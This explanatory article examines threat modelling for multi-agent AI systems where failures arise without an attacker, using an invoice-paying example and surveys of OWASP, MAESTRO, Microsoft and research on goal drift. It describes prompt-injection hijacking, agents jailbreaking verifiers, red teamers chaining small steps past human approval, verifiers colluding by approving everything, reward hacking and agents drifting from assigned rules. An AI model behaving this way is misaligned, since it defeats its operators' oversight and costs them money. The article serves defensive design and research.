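# Threat modelling for multi-agent AI systems when the failure comes from inside

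## What is a threat model, and why does it usually start with an attacker?

A threat model is a structured account of what in a system needs protection, what could harm it, by what path, and what its builders do about it. Engineers try to write one early because flaws are easier to fix in a diagram than in a finished product. The practice comes from computer security, where the source of harm is usually an adversary, a party that intends to misuse the system or make it fail. But groups of AI agents can also have internal failure modes, which arise from how the agents work or how they affect one another. The agents might, for example, pay the wrong people or destroy the wrong files without any adversary being involved.

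### Agents and the systems they form

An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats. Ordinary software surrounds the model. One layer, the harness, runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions, and turns the results back into text. Another, the scaffold, connects the model to files, web pages, code and memory. A language model that answers a single prompt is not an agent because it has no loop. Here, "plan" means to produce output that would count as planning if a person produced it, whether or not the model understands it.

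A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) name four ways this happens: messages, shared state (a memory or file that several agents read and write), joint decisions such as votes, and delegated work. The number of underlying models does not matter. Ten agents running on one model, each with its own instructions and context, still form a multi-agent system. A program that calls several models in sequence inside one participant is not a multi-agent system.

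Such systems often have an orchestrator that divides the work, an executor that carries out a step, and a verifier that checks the result. Accountants have long separated duties similarly, so that nobody can both initiate and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues count separation of duties among the practices that organisations can carry over from staff to agents.

In mid-2026 the same researchers consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The exception was programming, where commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Elsewhere, agents acting for different employees came into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. This contact is enough to meet the definition of a multi-agent system, so an organisation can have one without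 anyone setting out to build it.

### What goes into a threat model

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a typical method. A team first identifies what the system is for and who uses it, then lists its assets, meaning whatever has value and needs protection. These include money, passwords and less tangible things such as customer trust.

To reason about failure, the team needs protected properties as well as assets. These are statements that the system must keep true, such as "no payment without a matching order". Yang and colleagues count a drop in accuracy or a drift in behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated property or boundary. This rule is just as useful when there is no attacker, because without it every disappointing output would count as a threat.

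Next the team draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the main components and the data that moves between them. The diagram also shows trust boundaries, often as dashed red lines. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Data or authority that crosses a boundary must be checked before the receiving side accepts it.

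A threat model then describes the adversary. For multi-agent systems, Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions. An adversary may control content or services outside the system, act as an authorised user, control one or more of the agents, or control shared machinery such as the coordinator or the memory. A complete model also has to state capabilities, persistence, and whose property is at stake, because position alone does not determine what an adversary can do. For example, two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can rewrite messages or use a payment tool.

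Many teams use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, to identify threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft, according to Packt's *Reviewing the STRIDE threat model and use cases*. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each category with the kind of control that addresses it.

| Category | Meaning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Authentication |
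| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Holding permissions one should not have | Authorisation |

The team checks each element of the diagram against each of the six categories. A diagram with ten elements yields sixty questions, which is tedious but makes it harder to overlook a whole class of attack. Microsoft recommends the list mainly to beginners and warns that it cannot replace "thinking like an attacker", which it considers the hardest and most important part of the work.

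The standard format for describing a threat also includes an attacker. In Microsoft's guidance, a well-written threat has four parts: the threat actor who exploits the weakness, the preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. If nobody intends the harm, the first part is blank. The guidance does allow for accidents in one of its opening questions, which concerns components that become unavailable, but neither STRIDE nor the four-part format develops this further.

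Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modelling developed around deterministic software, which has known code paths and predictable outputs. In such software, a fault that appears without an attacker is an ordinary bug, and testers have a fair chance of finding it because the same input always gives the same result. An attacker looks for inputs that testers didn't try. It therefore made sense to leave bugs to testing and reserve threat modelling for attackers.

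That division of labour suits AI systems less well, because one input can produce different outputs on different runs. Microsoft therefore wants threat models for AI to cover failures that arise without malicious intent. The patterns it lists concern users who overestimate the system's abilities, apply its outputs outside their intended context, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot.

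### From the perimeter to zero trust

Defenders have changed their assumptions over time about where the attacker is. Perimeter security assumes that threats come from outside an organisation's network. Firewalls guard the network's edge, and anyone who has passed it and logged in can reach a broad collection of resources. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes how this approach broke down. Attackers who breached the edge could move freely from machine to machine, and remote work and cloud services left many organisations with no single edge to defend.

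The response is zero trust, an idea that a group called the Jericho Forum publicised in 2004 and that John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named. Under zero trust, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company's own network. A policy decision point checks who is asking and whether they may use that particular resource, then grants the least access the task requires. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

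Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the boarding area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource.

Zero trust is still an attacker-first doctrine. It assumes that an attacker is already on the network. Its checks cover identity and permission, and a party that passes both can still do harm. Rose and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database. Monitoring for unusual access patterns can catch some of this harm, but only if the harmful action looks unusual. An agent authorised to make payments would pass every check if it made a wrong payment of ordinary size to an ordinary supplier.

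### Insiders and Byzantine generals

Security also has a tradition of studying threats from people who already have access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and divides unintentional threats into negligence and accidents. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, as when someone holds a secure door open for a stranger. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. CISA adds that organisations can reduce accidents but can't prevent them completely.

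An insider threat comes close to an internal failure mode, except that the insider is a person. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new passages on AI cover its use to manipulate or deceive. The frameworks in the next section address whether an agent should itself count as an insider.

Distributed systems researchers went further and ignored the cause of a fault altogether. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack. Some may be traitors, who can tell different generals different things. The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal,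 it must be the order he sent.

This is impossible with three generals and one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander might be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, if loyal, must obey whatever the commander told him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

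A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all end up with the same reports and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so it needs four members for one fault and seven for two. This minimum applies when senders can freely invent the content of their messages. With signatures that nobody can forge, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

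For a computer, "loyal" just means "not faulty". A damaged sensor counts as a traitor if it sends a marginal signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1, even though the sensor intends nothing. This theory therefore treats malice and breakdown as the same thing. Could it serve as a ready-made threat model for groups of agents?

The 3f + 1 guarantee applies only in part. It holds if the designer can set a limit, f, on how many members will fail at once. Suppose four agents each err in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, two or more will err together in about 1.4% of cases. If all four share the flaw that causes the error, they will err together in 5% of cases, and the extra agents will give no protection. Yang and colleagues cite shared models, prompts and evidence sources as reasons why agents may behave alike.

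Agreement among processors also doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Lamport and colleagues note that if an input device is faulty, their method ensures only that all processors use the same value, which may be meaningless. Majority voting further assumes that healthy processors given the same input will produce the same output, which is a reasonable assumption for circuits but a poor one for language models.

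### Safety and security

Safety engineering is the tradition that relies least on an attacker. It studies accidents, which are unplanned events that cause a loss, and its practitioners look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, stresses that safety in this sense differs from reliability. Suppose a heater runs whenever a room is below 22 degrees and an air conditioner runs whenever it is above 20. At 21 degrees they work against each other all day, although inspecting either machine on its own would reveal no defect.

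Writers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with protection from unintentional harm and security with protection from intentional harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) likewise describes a different threat model for each, with safety covering inherent flaws and unintended faults and security covering deliberate attacks. Some writers instead use the direction of harm, so that a safe system does not harm its surroundings and a secure system is not vulnerable to harm from them. A group of agents that wastes its owner's money fits this second distinction badly, because the system has harmed itself.

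Leveson doubts that the line between accidents and attacks matters much. She argues that definitions are human inventions and should be judged by whether they help prevent losses, which favours a definition broad enough to cover both. This view has considerable merit. A mechanical limit on how fast a centrifuge can spin protects it from both a careless operator and malicious code such as the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

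Intent does affect how strong a protection must be. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* mostly treats failures alike whatever their cause, but it separates random malfunction from malice when it discusses signatures. A simple calculation with a randomly chosen number is enough to protect against random malfunction, because designers can make an accidental forgery as improbable as they like. If the faulty component may be guided by a "malicious intelligence", preventing forgery becomes a cryptography problem. The same is true of language models. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, measures that reduce accidental harm have not been robust enough against deliberate attack.

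Some defences built for attackers also protect against accidents, like the limit on the centrifuge, but others don't. A password check stops a stranger but does nothing about a typing error by a clerk who knows the password. Each control therefore needs to be examined against the kind of failure it is supposed to stop.

### An invoice system

The attacker-first method can be illustrated with a company that uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The orchestrator divides each day's invoices into lots, the executor pays them through the bank, and the verifier checks the payments against purchase orders. All three read and write one shared memory, which holds the invoices, supplier details and payment records. The main asset is the company's money, which leads to two protected properties: no payment is made without a matching order, and no order is paid twice.

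A security engineer would draw trust boundaries where invoices arrive from outside, where payment instructions go out to the bank, and around the shared memory. The engineer would examine the text of the invoices especially closely, because a language model receives data and instructions in a single stream and may treat one as the other. A STRIDE threat model might read as follows.

1. Spoofing: a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number. The company confirms every change of account through a separate channel.
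2. Tampering: an intruder alters a supplier's bank details in the shared memory. The company restricts who can write to those records and checks them for changes.
3. Repudiation: an employee slips a false invoice into the batch and later denies it. A protected log ties each entry to a named user.
4. Information disclosure: a competitor gains access to the memory and reads the prices. Encryption and access limits keep the records confidential.
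5. Denial of service: an attacker floods the intake with junk invoices so that real ones go unpaid. The company filters submissions and caps their number.
6. Elevation of privilege: an outsider hides instructions in an invoice, and the executor follows them and pays the outsider. The company marks invoice text as untrusted and lets the executor pay only approved accounts.

The list covers threats a company needs to guard against, and each one starts with somebody who wants something. Now suppose the orchestrator makes a mistake when dividing the batch and puts one genuine invoice into two lots. The executor pays both. The verifier checks each payment separately, finds a real purchase order behind it, and approves it. The company has now paid for the same order twice, even though the supplier is who it claims to be, the records are intact, and every agent has stayed within its permissions.

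## Which failures count as internal, and do current frameworks cover them?

The duplicate payment is an internal failure because it meets three necessary conditions: the agents broke a protected property by paying one order twice, there was no adversary, and the cause lay in the agents or in how they affected one another. A clumsy summary of the day's invoices would be only a quality problem, because every protected property would still hold. If a supplier had tricked the orchestrator into splitting the batch badly, the duplicate payment would be the result of an attack. A power cut at the bank would not count either, because its cause lies outside the agents and their interactions.

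### Attacks, compromised agents and internal failures

In an external attack, the adversary stays outside the system and works through material the system takes in. Yang and colleagues give the example of control-flow hijacking, in which an outsider plants text in content that the system reads. Honest agents relay the text to an agent that can run code or send emails, and that agent acts on it. Each step can look valid on its own, because the system is allowed to read outside content, the intermediate task seems reasonable, and the final request comes from another agent in the group. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces the whole path.

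A compromised agent belongs to the group, but an adversary controls it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, includes inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have and the orchestrator grants it extra access without checking. In the invoice system, an intruder who controlled the verifier could make it claim the right to issue payments.

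*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure with no adversary. In simulated road scenes, two driving agents had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the US convention of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each agent did what it was trained to do, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. The experimenters created the clash deliberately and used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the failure rate is no guide to real traffic.

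One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the failure would still happen without an adversary. The executor would not pay the fraudster without the fraudster's hidden instructions, but the double payment would happen anyway. Some weaknesses allow both kinds of harm. A dishonest supplier who noticed that long batches confuse the orchestrator could submit many small invoices and hope for a double payment. The threat model then needs two entries, because catching the supplier would not prevent accidental double payments.

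It is harder to tell whether a failure is internal when one agent attacks another. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes "emergent insider threats", in which agents attack each other because their objectives conflict or are slightly wrong. For example, an executor might jailbreak the verifier by writing text that gets the verifier to ignore its own rules. This counts here as an internal failure because the behaviour came from objectives that the system's own builders set. If an attacker had hidden the behaviour in the model beforehand, the executor would be a compromised agent. The verifier needs protection in both cases, but the builders would look for the cause in different places.

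*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats by source rather than intent. It lists three sources: outside adversaries, flawed system design such as vague roles or unclear tool permissions, and the language model itself, which may misread an instruction or invent a tool call. This is broader than most threat models. However, the paper puts all three under the heading "Adversaries", and its account of capabilities covers only what an attacker can do, such as controlling prompts. This part of the threat model doesn't help with a badly written role description, which has no such capabilities.

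Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, sort threats by whether they originate inside an agent, with an external adversary, or in the agent's interaction with tools and other agents. The interaction group includes both the spread of malicious information and "collective cognitive bias", so a team would still have to work out which threats in that group require an attacker. They also find that research on interaction between agents remains largely exploratory, while defences for a single model's prompts are well established.

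### What the frameworks cover

The best-known guidance for multi-agent AI systems comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's list of AI agent threats to systems with several agents. The guide uses MAESTRO, a method that Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) had introduced two months earlier.

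MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers. From lowest to highest, they are the underlying model, data operations, the toolkits used to build agents, the infrastructure agents run on, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance (which cuts across all the others), and the ecosystem in which agents interact with users and other applications. A team lists the threats in each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, rates each one by likelihood and impact, and plans countermeasures.

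Huang criticises older methods, including STRIDE, for neglecting interaction between agents. One example is agents competing for resources and "inadvertently creat[ing] a harmful outcome", which needs no attacker. But about 44 of the 50 threats listed under MAESTRO's seven layers describe an attack or a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The exceptions include biased security agents, badly configured logs that leak data, and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. The cross-layer threats include "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's wrong goal spreads to others, but the example given of a cause is poisoned data. Miscommunication between agents also appears, but in a scenario that begins when an attacker injects data into their channel.

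*MAESTRO*, an independent playbook based on the OWASP guide, treats coordination similarly. It covers race conditions, where the result depends on which process acts first, and deadlocks, where each process waits for the other. It classes them as security vulnerabilities on the grounds that an adversary might influence the timing. Yet even without an adversary, two executors could pay the same invoice at the same moment because neither had seen the other's record.

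The second version of the method, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), expands the seven layers to ten and includes cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity. This lets the method cover more internal failures, but the paper's summary still introduces the problem through compromised agents, which it calls "embedded insider threats".

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared the OWASP guide with research on multi-agent security and listed 17 classes of threat, ten that the guide misses and seven that it only partly covers. Fourteen of the 17 can happen without an attacker. The other three clearly require one: backdoors hidden in models, forbidden tasks split among several compliant agents, and the manipulation of people who maintain software.

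Partial coverage usually means that OWASP has a category for the same effect when someone causes it on purpose. For example, its guide covers deliberate manipulation of an agent's intent, but not goal drift in delegated chains, where a task changes a little each time one agent passes it to the next. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's scenario, a subordinate planner alters the strategy and the executor then completes an action that no longer serves the original goal. A filter for malicious instructions would not catch this because the chain contains none.

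Current frameworks leave a similar gap for emergent collusion. OWASP warns that a loss of trust can spread from agent to agent, but colluding agents agree too much. A verifier might accept everything the executor produces because both score well when tasks are marked successful. In the invoice system, this would remove the only check on a wrong payment before it reaches the bank, even if nobody had tampered with the verifier.

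The most awkward entry for security teams is harm caused by a security control. A filter that cleans up messages between agents may delete a detail that the receiving agent needed. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a filter that drops part of the context of a database query, so the database returns wrong or even sensitive data. A team that lists only attacks would record the filter as a protection and have nowhere to record the damage it can do.

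These scenarios are a sentence or two long, and they deliberately include failures that could happen as well as ones that have. The list is therefore good evidence of gaps in the guide, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur.

Microsoft started from experience instead. The first version of its taxonomy, in April 2025, rested largely on interviews and forecasts. The 2026 update draws on twelve months of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and adds seven failure modes:

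- compromise of the tools and components that an agent relies on
- hijacking of an agent's goal
- trust escalation between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session's context
- abuse of plugins and of the protocols that connect them
- disclosure of a system's internal design

All seven additions involve an attacker or a compromised component, or help an attacker to prepare. Red teaming would be expected to produce this result, because people whose job is to attack a system will find attacks and have little reason to leave it running undisturbed for a month to check for errors such as duplicate payments. The absence of internal failures from these additions is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

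In the same exercise, red teamers got past human approval by building up chains of small steps, none of which clearly needed review although the combined result did. Agents could produce such a chain by accident, and the person approving each step would find it no easier to notice. Microsoft's separate advice on risk in AI systems does call for threat models that include failures without malicious intent, so the gap is in these seven additions, not in the company's guidance as a whole.

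Hammond and colleagues discuss internal failures at the greatest length. They distinguish three failure modes by the agents' goals and how their operators want them to behave. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but their operators wanted them to compete, as in a market.

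Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures:

1. Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't.
2. Network effects: a small change in one agent or connection changes the behaviour of the whole group.
3. Selection pressures: training or competition favours undesirable behaviour.
4. Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
5. Commitment and trust: agents cannot make credible promises, so they miss out on mutual gains.
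6. Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.
7. Multi-agent security: the group creates new openings for attack.

Attackers are central only to the last factor, nearly the reverse of the proportions in MAESTRO. The report surveys risks but gives no method for working through the assets, trust boundaries and controls of a particular system. It also leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including the general problem of giving an agent the right goal. An executor that misreads an amount on its own would therefore be outside its scope, even though the company would still lose the money.

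The table compares coverage of four internal failures. The OWASP row follows the assessment by Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt.

| Framework | Goal drift in delegation | Collusion | Agents attacking agents | Spreading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP guide, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MAESTRO, Huang, 2025 | Partly, with poisoned data as the example | Named as a gap in older methods, not listed as a threat | Mainly when an agent is malicious or compromised | No |
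| Microsoft's 2026 additions | Only if an adversary redirects the goal | No | Only if an agent is compromised | Only if an adversary plants the data |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) makes a broader comparison, scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The worst-covered category, with an average score of 1.231, was non-determinism, the tendency of the same input to produce different results. Non-determinism also lets agents fail without an attacker's help. However, the study reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall, so the scores are more useful as a ranking than as measures of coverage. The list of threats came from a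 generative AI model told to "reason adversarially", with an expert checking the results, so it probably contains too few internal failures.

### A stricter standard

Yang and colleagues are stricter about what belongs in a security analysis. They describe each failure as a path from an adversary's starting position, through the interactions that carry the adversary's influence, to the harm to the system. All four starting positions they list belong to an adversary, so an internal failure has no starting position in their scheme. The research they reviewed also focuses on attackers. Of 44 works devoted to evaluating the security of multi-agent systems, only two, both about privacy, had no explicit attacker.

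Their second requirement, that drift or lower accuracy must break a stated protected property, is easier to apply to internal failures. It differs sharply from the definition used by Hammond and colleagues, who count agents as miscoordinating to the extent that they fall short of the best result they could have achieved together. By that definition, three agents that take an hour over a job they could have finished in fifty minutes have miscoordinated. This is sensible for research on cooperation, but a threat model built on it would have to cover an endless list of inefficiencies.

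The stricter rule works only if somebody has written down the right property. If the company had protected only "no payment without a matching order", the double payment would have passed, since a matching order existed. Such omissions are especially likely with internal failures, because nobody has thought about how an honest system might cause the harm. A team can reduce the problem by stating properties in terms of losses, such as "the company never pays more than it owes", and by treating drift as a warning even before it breaks anything.

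Even when a property is broken, the interaction between agents may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play, and propose removing the relation between the agents to test whether the effect remains.

- An inherited effect stays largely the same when the relation is gone.
- An interaction-amplified effect can occur without the relation, but interaction makes it more likely, more lasting, more harmful or wider in reach.
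- A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps are combined.
- A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that exists only between agents, such as the independence of two votes.

Suppose the three invoice agents make a double payment in 30 of 1,000 test batches. The company then gives the same batches to one agent that does the whole job. If the single agent also makes about 30 double payments, the failure is inherited, and the company would start with a better model or clearer instructions. If it makes ten, that would suggest that interaction amplifies the failure. If it makes none, that would suggest that the failure comes from combining the agents, although zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

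The comparison is confounded because replacing three agents with one also changes the instructions, the amount of text each agent reads and who holds which permissions. Yang and colleagues warn that such features often change together and recommend varying one at a time where possible. For example, the company could keep all three agents and let the verifier see every lot at once. If the double payments then stopped, the verifier had probably missed them because it couldn't see all the lots together.

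The driving experiment shows why the choice of comparison matters. Its failures look composition-induced, since pulling over to the right works unless the other car pulls over to the left. But the published comparison is between specialised and unspecialised models, so the agents' training changes as well as the relation between them. A closer test would pair two agents trained on the US convention and check whether the failures disappear.

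Removing an agent doesn't work for studying structurally multi-agent effects. If two agents are supposed to review a payment independently, taking one away leaves no independence to measure. The researcher has to keep both and vary how they relate, such as whether they can exchange messages. Yang and colleagues accept that loss of independence is a risk even without deliberate coordination, for instance when two agents share a model or a source. Internal failures therefore fit their list of harms but not their list of starting positions.

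Few researchers run these tests. Yang and colleagues found that 21 of the 44 evaluation works studied effects that could be inherited or amplified, but only six of these compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six works, many of them the same ones, studied effects with no single-agent equivalent, and 12 of these included a comparison focused on the relation. The rest may well have found real failures, but they do not establish that having several agents caused them or made them worse. This applies to research on attacks, which has received most of the effort, and claims about internal failures should meet the same standard.

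### Are agents insiders?

Some security writers want to count agents as insiders. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues for treating advanced models this way, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He says the design has to allow for both. His argument thus covers internal failures as well as compromised agents, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's use of the same comparison.

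Nadella wants companies to apply the controls they have developed for powerful employees to AI agents, by establishing each agent's identity, limiting its privileges, logging its actions and containing the damage it can cause. These controls must sit outside the model so that it cannot bypass them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports seven rules, including the emergency brake. According to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*, the proposals also include tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures.

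The comparison between agents and employees holds well for access and trust. Both work with valid credentials behind the company's outer defences, and others act on what they report. Limits on access contain harm whatever its cause. An executor that can spend at most €10,000 a day cannot lose more than that, whether a fraudster has taken it over or it has misread a decimal point. CISA's category of the accidental insider also fits an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account.

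Motive is less useful for explaining failures by agents than by human insiders. An investigator who suspects an employee can ask who had a grievance or needed money. The orchestrator that put one invoice into two lots had nothing to gain, so looking for a motive would waste time. The nearest equivalent is the objective that builders give an agent, which matters when agents compete or when a verifier scores well by approving everything. Builders can read the objective they wrote, but they cannot be sure that the agent is pursuing it.

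Deterrence fails more completely. The prospect of losing their job, reputation or freedom does much to keep employees honest and careful. A company can withdraw an agent's access after a mistake, but this only contains the damage. The next agent will be no more careful unless someone also changes its model, instructions or tools.

AI agents also differ from staff in how easily they can be copied. Hammond and colleagues point out that software-based AI systems are easy to duplicate, so one expensive model can run as millions of instances. Unlike one clerk's carelessness, a flaw in a model is present in every agent that runs on it. This weakens separation of duties, which assumes that a second person is unlikely to make the first person's mistake. Copying also helps, because a company can test an agent on thousands of old invoices before it handles any money and can correct every copy at once,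 neither of which is possible with staff.

The insider comparison also focuses on the access and conduct of individual agents. This suits a misread decimal point but not the two cars that block an ambulance. Neither car exceeded its authority, and a perfect log of each would show an agent following its training. Nadella recognises a related problem when companies use models to check other models. This can produce "nested black boxes", in which an opaque model sits inside an opaque system and another opaque model watches it. Insider controls can limit what each model is able to do, but they don't reveal whether the models' permitted actions combine to produce a result nobody wanted.

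## How does a goal change as agents work and delegate?

Limiting an agent's access does not keep it working towards the right goal. Suppose the invoice company instructs the orchestrator to pay suppliers on time, but never without a matching order. By the end of a busy week, the agents may still pay on time but no longer check for orders, although nobody has changed the instruction. This is goal drift, in which the goal that agents pursue gradually moves away from the one their operators gave them.

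Here, an agent's goal means a sentence in its context, the text that the model reads before it produces each output. The sentence is usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top. The model's internal settings stay fixed while it works, but the goal weakens when this sentence influences the next output less than it did before. This can happen in three ways. An agent can work for so long that the rest of the context outweighs the sentence. It can leave out a condition when it summarises the work for another agent. Or it can take over the history of an agent that has already drifted and continue in the same direction.

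### Drift, bad goals and reward hacking

A badly specified goal is wrong from the start. If the company had written only "pay suppliers on time", an executor that paid without an order would have followed its instructions. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. An executor that earns credit for closed invoices might mark them closed without paying anyone. In drift, the instruction was right and the agent followed it at first.

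Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, draw the same distinction for safety rules. They use "constraint drift" for cases where a rule may still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer governs the action that matters. In one of their examples, a coding agent's rule "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

Timing can help distinguish drift from a badly written goal. An agent with a badly written goal goes wrong on the first relevant case, while a drifting agent handles early cases correctly and later ones of the same kind wrongly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, but one of its examples is harder to classify. In that example, a verifier rejects good results because its role is to admit only answers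 beyond doubt. If the verifier has done this since its first case, a badly written role is the more likely explanation.

### One agent on a long task

At the start of a task, an agent's context holds little more than the system prompt and a first request. Each step adds new messages, the agent's reply, and tool results. After thirty steps, the goal is still there word for word, but it is one sentence in a long text made up largely of the agent's own earlier actions. Language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so these actions serve as examples to follow.

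*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure this. In its experiments, four models chose trades for an investment fund in a simulated market. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the stocks that served this goal were never the most profitable. The drift score is how far the share of available money invested in those stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

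In one setting, the agents received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal without directly telling them to switch. With a plain system prompt, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, greatly reduced the drift.

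In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. This is closer to an internal failure because nobody tried to persuade the agent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which added persuasive messages. Agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought new stocks of the wrong kind.

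Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift came from distance from the system prompt or from agents copying their own past behaviour. If distance were the cause, any long text in between should have the same effect. They replaced the profit-seeking history with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word), and in most cases drift fell sharply. If copying were the cause, meaningless past replies should also disrupt the agents. The researchers replaced the replies with random strings, and agents strayed further as these accumulated. The models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the main experiment, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The results favour copying over distance but do not settle the question.

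Prohibitions may be especially fragile. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept following rules that required an action long after they had started breaking rules that forbade one. The paper mainly attributes this to dilution, since by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 competes with 23 turns of other text. Agents may also be copying their earlier replies. An agent that must end every reply with a reference number gives itself an example to copy each time, whereas obeying "never email outsiders" produces no such example. Many protected properties, including "no payment without a matching order", are prohibitions.

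In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested three models on tasks closer to everyday work. They ran the models in OpenCode, an existing coding agent, on small invented codebases. Each run had 12 programming requests and one standing rule, and in some runs comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

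Many owners would welcome an agent that insists on a security check. Some of the comments also looked like new orders. One said that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that a different rule now applied, "effective immediately". A careful employee might obey such a notice, so the experiment measures a mixture of drift and reasonable responses to what looked like new information.

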